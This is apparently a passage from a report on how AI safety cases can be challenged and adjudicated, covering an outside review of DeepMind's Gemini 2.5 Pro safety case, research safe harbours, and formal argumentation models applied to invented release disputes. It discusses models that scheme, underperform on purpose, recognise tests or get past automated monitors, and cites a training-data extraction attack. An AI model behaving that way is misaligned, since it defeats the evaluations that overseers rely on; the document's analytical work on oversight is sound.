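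The review team had six members, who each gave about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. Before the project began, DeepMind clarified its main claim, and near the end it could comment on a draft. The team had little other contact with the company.

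The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It separates a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and aims for enough confidence that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. The members first read the case alone so that they would not adopt each other's opinions. Two of them then each checked every step of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also listed ways the model could cause harm and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias towards its own argument.

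They listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised. Several are objections to the claim that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still cause harm if somebody put the missing information in its prompt. A model that understood its situation but lacked stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. Tools and memory could also supply some of what the model lacks, and DeepMind had mostly tested the model without them.

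DeepMind's demand for top-level stealth is based on a comparison with employees, who supposedly cannot cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as counterexamples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

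Neither accident involved stealth, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a disastrous change. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody at either company was trying to do damage. A saboteur would also probably have to get many such changes past reviewers who were looking for them. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The criticism of the tests is stronger. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measure much the same thing, which is whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support, one in which the model must cover its tracks and one in which it must get past an automated monitor. DeepMind acknowledged that it had not ruled out that the model did badly on purpose. The reviewers concluded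 that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these skills on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

The safety case never defines "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind wrote that society should decide whether a given harm is severe. The reviewers replied that, since society has not agreed on an answer, the company must say which harms its case covers. Drawing on a New York law and a British government risk scale, they defined severe harm as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind never agreed to this definition, so it could reject a finding based on it without disputing the facts.

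The reviewers also lacked much of what they needed to judge the case:

- They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on releasing the model or had written it only as research.
- They did not know whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safeguards.
- "Internal deployment" might have meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- They had no hazard log or estimate of the remaining risk, and did not know whether DeepMind had either.

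Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not support a decision as serious as deploying a model that could do severe harm. They don't claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. They praise the case as unusually explicit and attribute many of its gaps to the state of the field. Their objection seems right, but if DeepMind meant the case only as research, it was not intended to support a deployment decision.

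DeepMind could comment on a draft of the review but had no duty to, and the published paper records no reply. No third party had to decide whether the 20 defeaters were sound. Many would have met the NRC's formal requirements, because each names the claim it disputes and most give reasons. But the NRC's process starts before a licence is granted, and this review came out long after the model's release. DeepMind had said its case would cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, so the case had expired by the time the review appeared.

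The reviewers worried that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. This worry is justified as long as outsiders can challenge only what a company chooses to publish. DeepMind drew four person-months of criticism by publishing, which a company that published nothing would have avoided.

### Legal risks for independent researchers

Barrett and colleagues could work from a published paper. Researchers who test a model directly also take a legal risk, because finding a flaw often requires breaking the developer's terms of service, for example by bypassing safeguards. The company can close their accounts. In the United States it might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Even if a lawsuit is unlikely, a graduate student may decide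 the project isn't worth the risk.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could help the developer decide who counts as a genuine researcher. Criminals could pose as researchers, but a safe harbour would protect them only if they followed its rules, and they can already open accounts under false names.

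A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at every major developer, and a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected. Such a centre matters because models often share weaknesses. In 2023, for instance, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal parts of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. A coordination centre could have warned other developers in that time.

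Most progress on both proposals has been voluntary. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, and the next round of exemptions is due in 2027. Federal prosecutors have had a policy since 2022 of not charging good-faith security researchers, but it doesn't bind companies, and a study of whether a model gives dangerous advice may not count as security research. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for people who find software flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, but this doesn't protect researchers who test other companies' models.

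A safe harbour secures researchers' right to object, but it does not give them access to confidential evidence or require the developer to fix the flaws they report. Disclosure programmes come closer to giving researchers standing if the developer also promises to reply by a fixed date.

### A public statement against Anthropic

Public campaigns rely on pressure instead. On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping, in February, its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance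 faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatories had the right to object and used it effectively. But no body had to decide whether they were right, and Anthropic could have ignored them without breaking any rule. More signatures would not have changed this, because neither Anthropic's own procedure nor any outside body requires a ruling on a petition.

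The statement would also have made a poor contention. It is about a whole company rather than a specific claim in one of Anthropic's risk reports, so a reviewer would first have to decide what makes an AI company "safe". Somebody could instead argue more narrowly that a particular risk report underestimates the danger because the company no longer promises to pause. Anthropic could answer that with evidence, and a third party could rule on it. But safety researchers and accelerationists might not all sign the narrower challenge, because they agree about Anthropic but not about how fast AI should advance.

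## A neutral third party who decides: the formal model of adjudication

A judge can end a lawsuit even if neither side concedes. In *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, Henry Prakken (2008) modeled this as a game with exact rules. He added a neutral adjudicator to the two players of a persuasion dialogue, so each side has to convince the adjudicator rather than its rival.

### The moves and the current winner

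A plaintiff makes a claim and a defendant disputes it. In the pleadings phase these two adversaries argue while the adjudicator keeps order. In the decision phase only the adjudicator speaks. Every reply is either an attack on an earlier move or a surrender to it:

| Move | What the player does | Possible attacks | Possible surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States a position | Why | Concede |
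| Why | Disputes a statement and asks for reasons | Argue, burden, or "why" about the opposite statement | Retract |
| Argue | Gives reasons for a statement | Why (about a premise), or a counterargument | Concede |
| Concede | Accepts a statement | None, unless illegal | None |
| Retract | Withdraws a statement | None, unless illegal | None |
| Burden (adjudicator only) | Orders one side to produce evidence | None | None |
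| Illegal (adjudicator only) | Strikes out a move, such as one that uses inadmissible evidence | None | None |
| Pass | Ends a turn | None | None |
| Terminate (adjudicator only) | Closes the pleadings, or later the whole dispute | None | None |

The adjudicator can strike out any of the first five kinds of move. After an adversary's turn, the adjudicator rules on whether its moves were admissible, allocates the burden if necessary, and then closes the pleadings or lets them continue. If they continue, the next turn goes to whoever is losing.

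To determine who is winning, Prakken labels every move "in" or "out". A move is in if nobody has attacked it, if every attack on it is out, or if the other side has surrendered to it. It is out if at least one attack on it is in. The plaintiff is currently winning if the opening claim is in, and otherwise the defendant is.

Suppose a plaintiff claims a debt, the defendant asks why, and the plaintiff produces a contract. Nobody has attacked the argument from the contract, so it is labelled "in". The defendant's question is therefore "out", the claim is "in" again, and the plaintiff is winning. If the defendant then disputes the signature, all three labels flip. A party who concedes one premise of an argument can still attack the others.

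### Three burdens of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several different things. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), separate three:

- **Burden of production.** This is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. A party that has the duty and offers nothing loses the issue at once.
- **Burden of persuasion.** This is the duty to convince the adjudicator of a statement by the end of the dispute. If the adjudicator is still undecided, the party with this burden loses the issue.
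- **Tactical burden.** This is the pressure on whichever party would probably lose if the dispute stopped now. Nobody assigns it, and it can change sides with every new argument.

The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. Safety cases could use the same split. An evaluator would need some evidence that a model had underperformed on purpose, and the developer would then have to show that it had not. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test for contentions, a challenger similarly needs some evidence but not proof.

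*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) shows formally that allocating the burden of persuasion can also produce a single outcome when conflicting arguments would otherwise leave the matter undecided.

A common reason for placing a burden on a party is that it has better access to the evidence. Leenes, in *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* (2001), gives the example of a patient who sues a doctor. The doctor can show far more easily that the treatment was careful than the patient can show that it was not, so a judge may move the burden to the doctor. In a 1987 case, the Dutch supreme court left the burden of proof with the patient but required the doctor to supply enough facts for the patient to base an argument on. A developer that holds all of a model's training records is in much the same position as the doctor.

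### How the adjudicator decides

In the decision phase, the adjudicator considers whether each argument's premises hold, whether they would support the conclusion if nobody objected, and whether the argument survives the objections. If the premises do not support the conclusion, the adjudicator adds an undercutting argument. If two sound arguments conflict, the adjudicator uses a priority argument to state which is stronger and why. If the adjudicator says nothing against an argument, it stands.

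Prakken illustrates this with an invented dispute over 500 euros. The plaintiff relies on a signed sales contract. The defendant replies that the signature is not hers and that she was insane at the time, and produces a court document declaring her insane. The plaintiff submits a laboratory report that the document is forged, but the judge strikes it out because it arrived too late. The plaintiff then argues that he could not have known about her insanity because she looked normal.

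The judge decides the signature issue with a priority argument. The signature resembles three known to be the defendant's and differs from one, and the judge finds the resemblance more convincing than the difference. On insanity, the judge undercuts the plaintiff's argument because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register. The plaintiff therefore loses the case, although he won the argument about the signature.

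### A dispute over test scores

The same rules can decide an invented dispute over a safety case. The developer is the plaintiff and an outside evaluator is the defendant. The developer has the burden of persuasion throughout. The table leaves out passes:

| No. | Player | Move | Replies to | Current winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Claim: the model is safe to release | – | Developer |
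| 2 | Evaluator | Why? | 1 | Evaluator |
| 3 | Developer | Argue: it scored low on tests of dangerous skills, and low scores show that a model is safe | 2 | Developer |
| 4 | Evaluator | Concede: the scores were low | 3 | Developer |
| 5 | Evaluator | Argue: low scores do not show safety here, since the model recognised the tests | 3 | Evaluator |
| 6 | Developer | Why believe that it recognised them? | 5 | Developer |
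| 7 | Evaluator | Why believe that it did not? | 6 | Evaluator |
| 8 | Adjudicator | Burden: the developer must produce evidence that it did not | 6 | Evaluator |
| 9 | Developer | Argue: it did not, since the logs in a confidential appendix never mention a test | 5 | Developer |

At move 7 each side is asking the other for evidence, so the adjudicator has to decide which side must provide it. The adjudicator gives the burden of proof to the developer because the developer has the logs.

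The adjudicator must next rule on the appendix, which the evaluator has not been allowed to read. Suppose the adjudicator admits it. The evaluator answers with 200 transcripts from an earlier version of the model, 30 of which mention a test. This attack puts move 9 out, so the evaluator is winning when the pleadings close. But the adjudicator then adds a priority argument that the logs outweigh the transcripts because the logs come from the version the developer wants to release. The transcripts are now out, which puts move 9 in, move 5 out and move 3 in. Move 2 is therefore out, the opening claim is in, and the developer wins.

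Suppose instead that the adjudicator strikes out the appendix because the evaluator could not check it. Move 9 then stays out and the developer has no other evidence, so the evaluator wins without showing that the model recognised any test.

That result can reverse if the adjudicator instead rules at move 8 that the evaluator must produce the evidence. The evaluator then relies on its 200 transcripts, but in the decision phase the adjudicator undercuts this argument, because transcripts from an earlier version do not show what the release version noticed. The developer wins even without the appendix.

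| Who must produce evidence | Appendix admitted | Appendix struck out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer wins | Evaluator wins |
| Evaluator | Developer wins | Developer wins |

The model is equally dangerous in all four cases. A reader who knows only that the developer won cannot tell whether it had good evidence or a favourable ruling on the burden of proof, so the adjudicator should publish the rulings along with the result.

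Prakken's adjudicator can only strike out a move or let it stand, and neither ruling is satisfactory for the appendix. Letting it stand allows the developer to rely on evidence that its opponent cannot test, while striking it out may discard the best evidence available. A procedure that let the evaluator read the logs in confidence would be better.

### Standards of proof

The result also depends on how strong the winning argument has to be. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, define three standards. In the dispute over test scores, they would apply to the statement that the model did not recognise the tests:

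| Standard | What the statement needs | Result if the logs outweigh the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for it whose premises hold | Met, though the opposite statement meets it too |
| Best argument | An argument for it that outweighs every argument against it | Met |
| Dialectical validity | An argument for it, and no argument against it whose premises hold | Not met while the transcripts count for anything |

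The evaluator would therefore win under the strictest standard, even if the adjudicator found the developer's evidence more convincing. Gordon and colleagues illustrate how much the standard matters with the example of O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in criminal court but lost a later civil case about the same killings.

Carneades also lets the designers of a review allocate burdens in advance by sorting an argument's premises into three types. An ordinary premise always needs support. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and its proponent must then support it. An exception counts only if the other side produces evidence for it. Reviewers could treat "the model did not recognise the tests" as an assumption, so that questioning it would be enough to oblige the developer to support it. If they made "the model recognised the tests" an exception, the evaluator would need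 evidence before the developer had to respond.

Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, later replaced the simple ranking of arguments with weights between 0 and 1. Suppose the adjudicator gives the logs 0.8 and the transcripts 0.4. The logs meet the civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, because they weigh more. The "clear and convincing" standard also requires their weight to exceed one threshold and their lead to exceed another. The logs meet it if those thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3. Proof beyond reasonable doubt also requires the strongest opposing argument to fall below a third threshold. If that threshold is 0.2, the developer fails because the transcripts weigh 0.4. Gordon and Walton leave the thresholds to the rules of each proceeding.

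They also insist that these weights are not probabilities. Giving the claim that a model is safe a weight of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance the model is safe. An objective such as "less than one chance in ten million a year" belongs in the claim itself, and the standard of proof determines how good the argument for that claim must be.

### A real dispute over a tent

*Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* (Prakken, 2007) also applies the model to a real Dutch case from the 1970s about who owned a large camping tent. Nieborg said he had bought the tent from a friend, van der Velde, for 850 guilders. He and his wife had supposedly paid by painting van der Velde's house and doing housework. Van der Velde said he had only lent the tent. He took it back by force and sold it to someone else, and Nieborg sued the buyer.

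The district court ordered Nieborg to prove that he had owned the tent. He appealed and lost, then appealed to the High Court, which divided the burden of proof. Nieborg had to prove that he had lost the tent against his will, and the new owner had to prove that it had been a loan. Both succeeded, so the new owner won.

But when Prakken entered the arguments into the model, Nieborg won. The judge had relied on three witnesses without answering two of Nieborg's attacks on them, and under the model's rules an unanswered attack stands. Dutch judges don't have to answer every argument about evidence, so the judgment was lawful, but Prakken thought its reasoning was incomplete. He concluded that the model is better suited to analysing disputes than to running them.

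That would still be useful for safety cases. A reviewer could map a finished decision this way to find objections the adjudicator never answered. For example, if somebody had ruled on the 20 defeaters in the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, the map would show whether they had dealt with all 20. But reviewers would have to interpret vague arguments, as Prakken often had to, and they might reasonably disagree about the result.

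### Neutrality

In Prakken's game, the adjudicator is neutral because they cannot make claims, argue or concede during the pleadings, and so have no position to defend. A chief executive who decides on the company's own safety case is not neutral in this sense, because one player is then effectively both plaintiff and adjudicator.

Even with separate roles, a biased adjudicator could strike out everything the evaluator says without breaking any rule of the game. The adjudicator also has no way to state reasons for a ruling on the burden of production, so bias would be harder to detect.

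*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) goes further by adding a separate AI adjudicator to a debate between AI models. The adjudicator makes no arguments, holds no belief about the question and cannot see the debaters' personas. For each challenge and rebuttal, it finds the challenge valid, the rebuttal valid or the matter unresolved. Its designers also choose its systems of logic and ethics and the weight each gets. So even if its verdicts don't depend on who is speaking, they still depend on whose ethics it applies. Hiding identities would do little for a frontier safety case, because everyone usually knows who built the model.

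### Agreements between the two sides

Under rule R14 of the game, the adjudicator must end the dispute if the defendant concedes the main claim or the plaintiff retracts it. Dutch civil courts defer to the parties even more. According to Leenes, they must accept any fact on which both parties agree, even if the court knows it is false. This is reasonable in a dispute over 500 euros, since people who concede too much lose their own money. But an evaluator may wrongly concede that a model is safe because it has run out of time or wants another contract from the developer, and the public then bears the risk.

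Under R14, the adjudicator can still attack a weak premise in the decision phase if the evaluator overlooked it, but not if the evaluator conceded the whole claim.

For safety cases, the rules should let the adjudicator ask "why?" about a conceded claim, so that the developer has to defend it even if no opponent disputes it. Existing formal work provides part of this. Prakken and Sartor describe a "burden of argument", under which an adjudicator cannot accept a statement unless somebody has argued for it. Ordinary premises in Carneades similarly need support even when nobody questions them. However, someone still has to think of the objections, and the 2026 debate system does not solve this because its adjudicator rules only on challenges that a debater has raised.

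### Rulings that nobody can reverse

After the adjudicator answers a move with "burden" or "illegal", rule R12 forbids any further reply to that move, and nobody can attack the ruling itself. In the dispute over test scores, the developer therefore could not object that it had offered to show the evaluator the appendix. The tent case would also have gone differently under R12, because the district court's ruling on the burden would have been final. Prakken's reconstruction omits that ruling and starts from the High Court's version.

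To allow appeals, the game would need a new move that attacks a ruling. If the appeal succeeded, the ruling would be labelled "out" and the players could recalculate every label that depended on it. Someone other than the original adjudicator should decide the appeal. A limit of one appeal per ruling would stop a developer or evaluator from delaying the decision indefinitely.

Existing research covers part of this for burdens. Prakken points to formal accounts of debates about who should bear them, and Carneades allows burdens to change during a dialogue. Prakken left for future research the debates about whether a move is admissible. Reopening a dispute after the final decision is a separate problem, because no player can move once the adjudicator has closed the decision phase.

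### More than two adversaries

The biology-model dispute had five parties and four proposals, but Prakken's game allows only two adversaries. Adding more would break some of the other rules. For example, the next turn goes to the current loser, but several parties could be losing at once. The winner also depends on a single claim, so the adjudicator could reject general release without choosing any of the other three proposals.

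Each proposal would need its own opening claim, and the game would need rules for taking turns and for comparing the proposals that survive. It might also need a new way to make sure the argument ends. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) notes that most argumentation protocols cover only two parties, who both hear every move and accept rules such as a ban on repetition. These conditions guarantee that the dialogue ends, but not in more general settings.

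The 2026 debate system allows several debaters, so it can take more challengers. But its adjudicator judges one challenge and one rebuttal at a time, and so splits the dispute into pairs in the way Lewiński and Aakhus criticise. A developer could contradict itself in two exchanges and still win both. To catch this, the adjudicator would need to compare the developer's answers across the whole dispute.

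### An adjudicator who cannot investigate

Prakken's adjudicator can order a party to produce evidence but cannot look for any. This reflects Dutch civil procedure, where, as Leenes explains, the court does no fact-finding of its own. A technical regulator might be able to test the AI model, and could then discover a danger that the evaluator had missed or find that the evaluator's objection was wrong.

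The adjudicator would need a move for ordering or running a test, and a way to decide which tests are worth running. Later research helps with that decision. Daphne Odekerken, in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), describes systems for Dutch law enforcement that draw a provisional conclusion from incomplete information, then check whether it is stable, meaning that no further information could change it. If it is not stable, they identify which missing information is relevant. These calculations are hard in theory, but approximate methods are fast enough for practical use. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies a similar problem for whole sets of arguments.

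Suppose the adjudicator has struck out the appendix in the dispute over test scores. Running the same tests another thousand times would be irrelevant, because more low scores mean little if the model recognises the tests. Disguising the tests as ordinary work could change which side wins, so a regulator should do that first.

Relevance calculations do not give the parties a right to answer what the regulator finds. Prakken's game already has this problem. In the dispute over 500 euros, the judge mentioned the court's register only after the pleadings had closed, so the plaintiff could not reply that the register had been unavailable. If a regulator ran disguised tests at that stage, it would have to reopen the pleadings. Otherwise, the developer could lose because of a faulty test it had no chance to question.

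## Acceptance that depends on an audience's values

Two reviewers can believe the same test results and still disagree about releasing a model, because one cares more about helping people soon and the other about avoiding mistakes. In Prakken's game, the adjudicator resolves such a disagreement with a priority argument, but no rule covers where the priorities should come from. In one branch of argumentation theory, they come from the values of whoever is judging.

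### Arguments and attacks

The theory starts from a very simple model. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignored the content of arguments and recorded only which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a list of pairs (x, y) such that x attacks y. Further definitions pick out the arguments that can stand together:

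- A set is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set **defends** an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

Dung gives the example of a man and a woman whose countries are at war. He says that her government is blocking peace talks because it refuses to recognise his. She replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. He then says that hers is a terrorist government. If she has no answer, his second argument defends his first, and his two arguments form the only preferred extension.

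Some frameworks have more than one preferred extension. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which suggests he wasn't. Each argument attacks the other, so each forms a preferred extension by itself, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them.

If the attacks never run in a circle, there is exactly one preferred extension. You can find it by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, deleting everything those arguments attack, and repeating with what is left.

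### Adding values

In Dung's model, an attack by an accepted argument always succeeds. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon dropped this assumption in his 2003 paper *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. He gives the example of people who agree that higher taxes promote equality and lower taxes promote enterprise, and who regard both equality and enterprise as good, but who disagree about taxes because they rank the two values differently.

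Bench-Capon knew such disputes from his earlier work as a trainee policy maker in the British civil service, where he drafted arguments and a minister chose which ones to use in Parliament (Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner, 2013, *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research*). By "values" he means social goods such as health or equality.

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩. The first two are Dung's. V is a set of values, and val gives each argument the one value that accepting it would promote or defend. P is the set of possible audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values, so people with the same ranking belong to the same audience. The central definition is:

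*x defeats y for an audience if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x).*

An attack therefore fails only if the audience strictly prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's, so it succeeds if both arguments have the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. Deleting the failed attacks leaves an ordinary Dung framework for that audience. Bench-Capon proved that each complete ranking of the values then gives exactly one preferred extension, as long as no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value.

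An argument is objectively acceptable if it stands for every ranking of the values, and subjectively acceptable if it stands for at least one. In practice, writers use "subjectively acceptable" only for arguments that stand for some rankings but not all. An objectively acceptable argument is not necessarily true, but nobody can reject it by ranking the values differently.

### Six rankings of one release

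Suppose a company wants to release a model that finds flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair their networks, and criminals could use it to break in. The reviewers have four arguments:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Release the model now | Early benefit | – |
| B: The safeguard tests are unreliable | Caution | A |
| C: Confidential evidence shows the safeguards hold, and delay would cost defenders | Early benefit | B |
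| D: The public cannot inspect that evidence | Accountability | C |

Without values, D stands because nothing attacks it. It removes C, so B stands and A falls. With values, the result depends on the ranking:

| Ranking, highest first | Attacks that fail | Arguments that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability, early benefit, caution | B on A | D, B, A |
| Accountability, caution, early benefit | C on B | D, B |
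| Early benefit, accountability, caution | D on C, B on A | D, C, A |
| Early benefit, caution, accountability | D on C, B on A | D, C, A |
| Caution, accountability, early benefit | C on B | D, B |
| Caution, early benefit, accountability | D on C, C on B | D, C, B |

D is accepted under all six rankings, so it is objectively acceptable. B is accepted under four, C under three, and A under the three that place early benefit above caution.

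In the first ranking, A and B are both accepted although B attacks A. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, read such a result as "even though y, I will accept x". A committee with this ranking would release the model while admitting that the tests were unreliable.

C and D make no difference to whether A is accepted. If early benefit outranks caution, B's attack on A fails regardless of C. If caution outranks early benefit, B defeats A, and C cannot defeat B because C has the same value as A. Bench-Capon showed that this holds generally, so anyone tracing a chain of attackers backwards can stop when a value repeats.

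A campaign group could therefore have its argument about secrecy accepted and still fail to stop the release. To stop it, the group would have to argue directly that nobody should release a model on evidence the public cannot inspect. If D attacked A as well as C, A would be accepted only under the two rankings that put early benefit first.

### The adjudicator's ranking

People holding each of the six rankings could all agree that the tests have gaps, that the confidential evidence supports the safeguards, and that the public cannot see that evidence. They could still disagree about A without any of them being mistaken, and more tests might not resolve the disagreement. An adjudicator who has to decide on A must therefore rank either early benefit or caution first.

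Judges face the same problem. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss a New York case from 1805 in which Pierson killed and carried off a fox that Post was chasing with hounds. One argument for Post was that hunting vermin is useful and deserves encouragement. Pierson's side argued that pursuit alone does not amount to possession, a rule that keeps the law clear. The court put clarity first and ruled for Pierson.

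An adjudicator can adopt a ranking of values set by someone else, as when a judge follows the purposes of a statute, or can choose one and defend it. Bench-Capon writes that a judge's verdict needs an argument meant to convince the parties, other judges and the public. In a safety dispute, an adjudicator who sides with the developer because early benefit outweighed caution should say so and explain why, so that the losing side can see what decided the case. Writing only that the developer's argument was stronger would not be enough. Whether the adjudicator had the authority to choose that ranking is a question of legitimacy.

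In persuasion, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say, the ranking of values that matters is the listener's. A developer cannot persuade a government institute that puts caution first by repeating how much defenders would gain. It has to answer B with better evidence about the tests, or persuade the institute to change its ranking. In deliberation, the parties must settle on a plan together and nobody can impose a ranking, so they also have to find one that everybody can accept.

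### Why facts come first

A ranking of values cannot make a statement true. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the philosopher John Searle's idea of direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the one world there is, whereas people act to make the world fit what they want. Enough information should in principle settle a disagreement about the world, but people may reasonably want different futures.

Bench-Capon therefore treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest. He gives the example of Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin by accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. Someone might object that Hal put Carla's life at risk. If she had plenty of insulin, the objection fails for every audience, because the amount she had does not depend on how highly an audience values life.

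If nobody knows how much insulin she had, two factual arguments attack each other and no ranking of values can decide between them. When the aim is persuasion, Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded settle a doubtful fact whichever way suits them. Applied to a safety case, this would give sceptics the benefit of the doubt, much as placing the burden of persuasion on the developer does.

In the release example, if the reviewers labelled B as a fact, C could never defeat it, and A would be defeated under all six rankings. But "unreliable" combines a measurement with a judgement. It is a fact that attackers got past the safeguards in 3 of 1,000 attempts. The claim that three is too many for a release is an argument from caution, and B should contain only that claim.

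Suppose the developer then says its logs show that all three attempts produced harmless answers. This is a factual attack on B. If the logs are sound, every audience must reject B, and A is accepted under all six rankings. If the evaluator shows that the logs are faulty, A is again accepted under only three. D cannot settle whether the logs are sound, because secrecy makes errors harder to find but does not make the logs false. The reviewers need to examine the logs before anyone discusses rankings.

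Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow this order in a model of a British debate about speed cameras. They first assume that cameras would make drivers slow down and that slower driving would save lives. They then rank four values: the government's budget, life, freedom (mainly privacy) and compliance with speed limits. With this ranking, the government installs cameras because it cannot afford to educate drivers instead, but if freedom is ranked above life, it does nothing.

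If drivers would keep speeding, the original ranking still favours cameras, but only because they help the budget. The decision is the same, but a driver who had accepted cameras as a way to save lives would have good reason to complain.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also consider a government that can afford education and values life above both budget and freedom. Cameras and education would then both save lives, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education because it does not override the privacy objection. Reviewers of an AI model could similarly prefer giving it only to vetted defenders if that brought nearly all the early benefit of a general release, since they would have less reason to override the argument from caution.

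### Who assigns the values?

Whoever labels the arguments has a lot of power over the result. A developer could say that C is really about caution, because networks stay exposed to attack while defenders wait. C would then defeat B whenever C itself stood. Small changes to the model have large effects:

| Change to the example | Rankings in which A stands |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 |
| D also attacks A | 2 of 6 |
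| C's value is caution | 5 of 6 |
| B counts as a fact | 0 of 6 |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that the parties should derive the labels from the arguments themselves. They use a standard form for practical arguments: in these circumstances, we should do this, which will have these consequences, achieve this goal and promote this value. A reviewer can then ask seventeen critical questions, including whether the circumstances are real, whether the goal promotes the stated value, whether another action would achieve the same goal, and whether the value is legitimate. If a company's real reason for an early launch were to beat a competitor, asking whether the value is legitimate would reveal that.

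This makes labels open to challenge, but it does not always produce a single right one. Delay can be both a loss of benefit and a danger. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends the theory to arguments that promote several values, which suits C better. Reviewers could also work through the example under each plausible labelling. If whether A is accepted depends on the labelling, the label is part of the dispute and needs its own ruling.

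### Can rankings be stable?

Few people begin a review with a complete ranking of their values. Searle argued that people usually work out their preferences by reasoning about what to do, so theorists cannot assume those preferences exist beforehand. A party might also choose whatever ranking produces the result it wants.

Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne accept Searle's point. In their method, participants begin with some arguments they want to accept and others they want to reject, then use a dialogue to find out whether any ranking of values fits those choices. Somebody who wants to release the model but disregard the secret evidence must rank accountability first, early benefit second and caution last. No ranking allows somebody to reject both A and B, so anyone who wants to do so must change their choices. People can discover their values during the debate, but they have to apply them consistently.

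In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon treat the ranking of values itself as an argument that others can attack. For example, an evaluator could accept that early benefit outranks caution for a translation tool but reject that ranking for a model that finds software flaws.

Experiments give some evidence that groups have steady priorities. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in one summary of the research, about half of responders rejected offers below 30 per cent. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that three value profiles, for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life, came very close to predicting how people in 15 small societies had played. The test is limited because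 earlier experiments had already suggested which values to include.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), which models a dispute over whether a bank must refund a customer, notes that courts may differ about which values come first and that these priorities may shift over time. A safety decision could also go out of date if the ranking of values changes, even when the model has not, so the adjudicator should record the ranking next to the evidence.

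### Does this excuse weak evidence?

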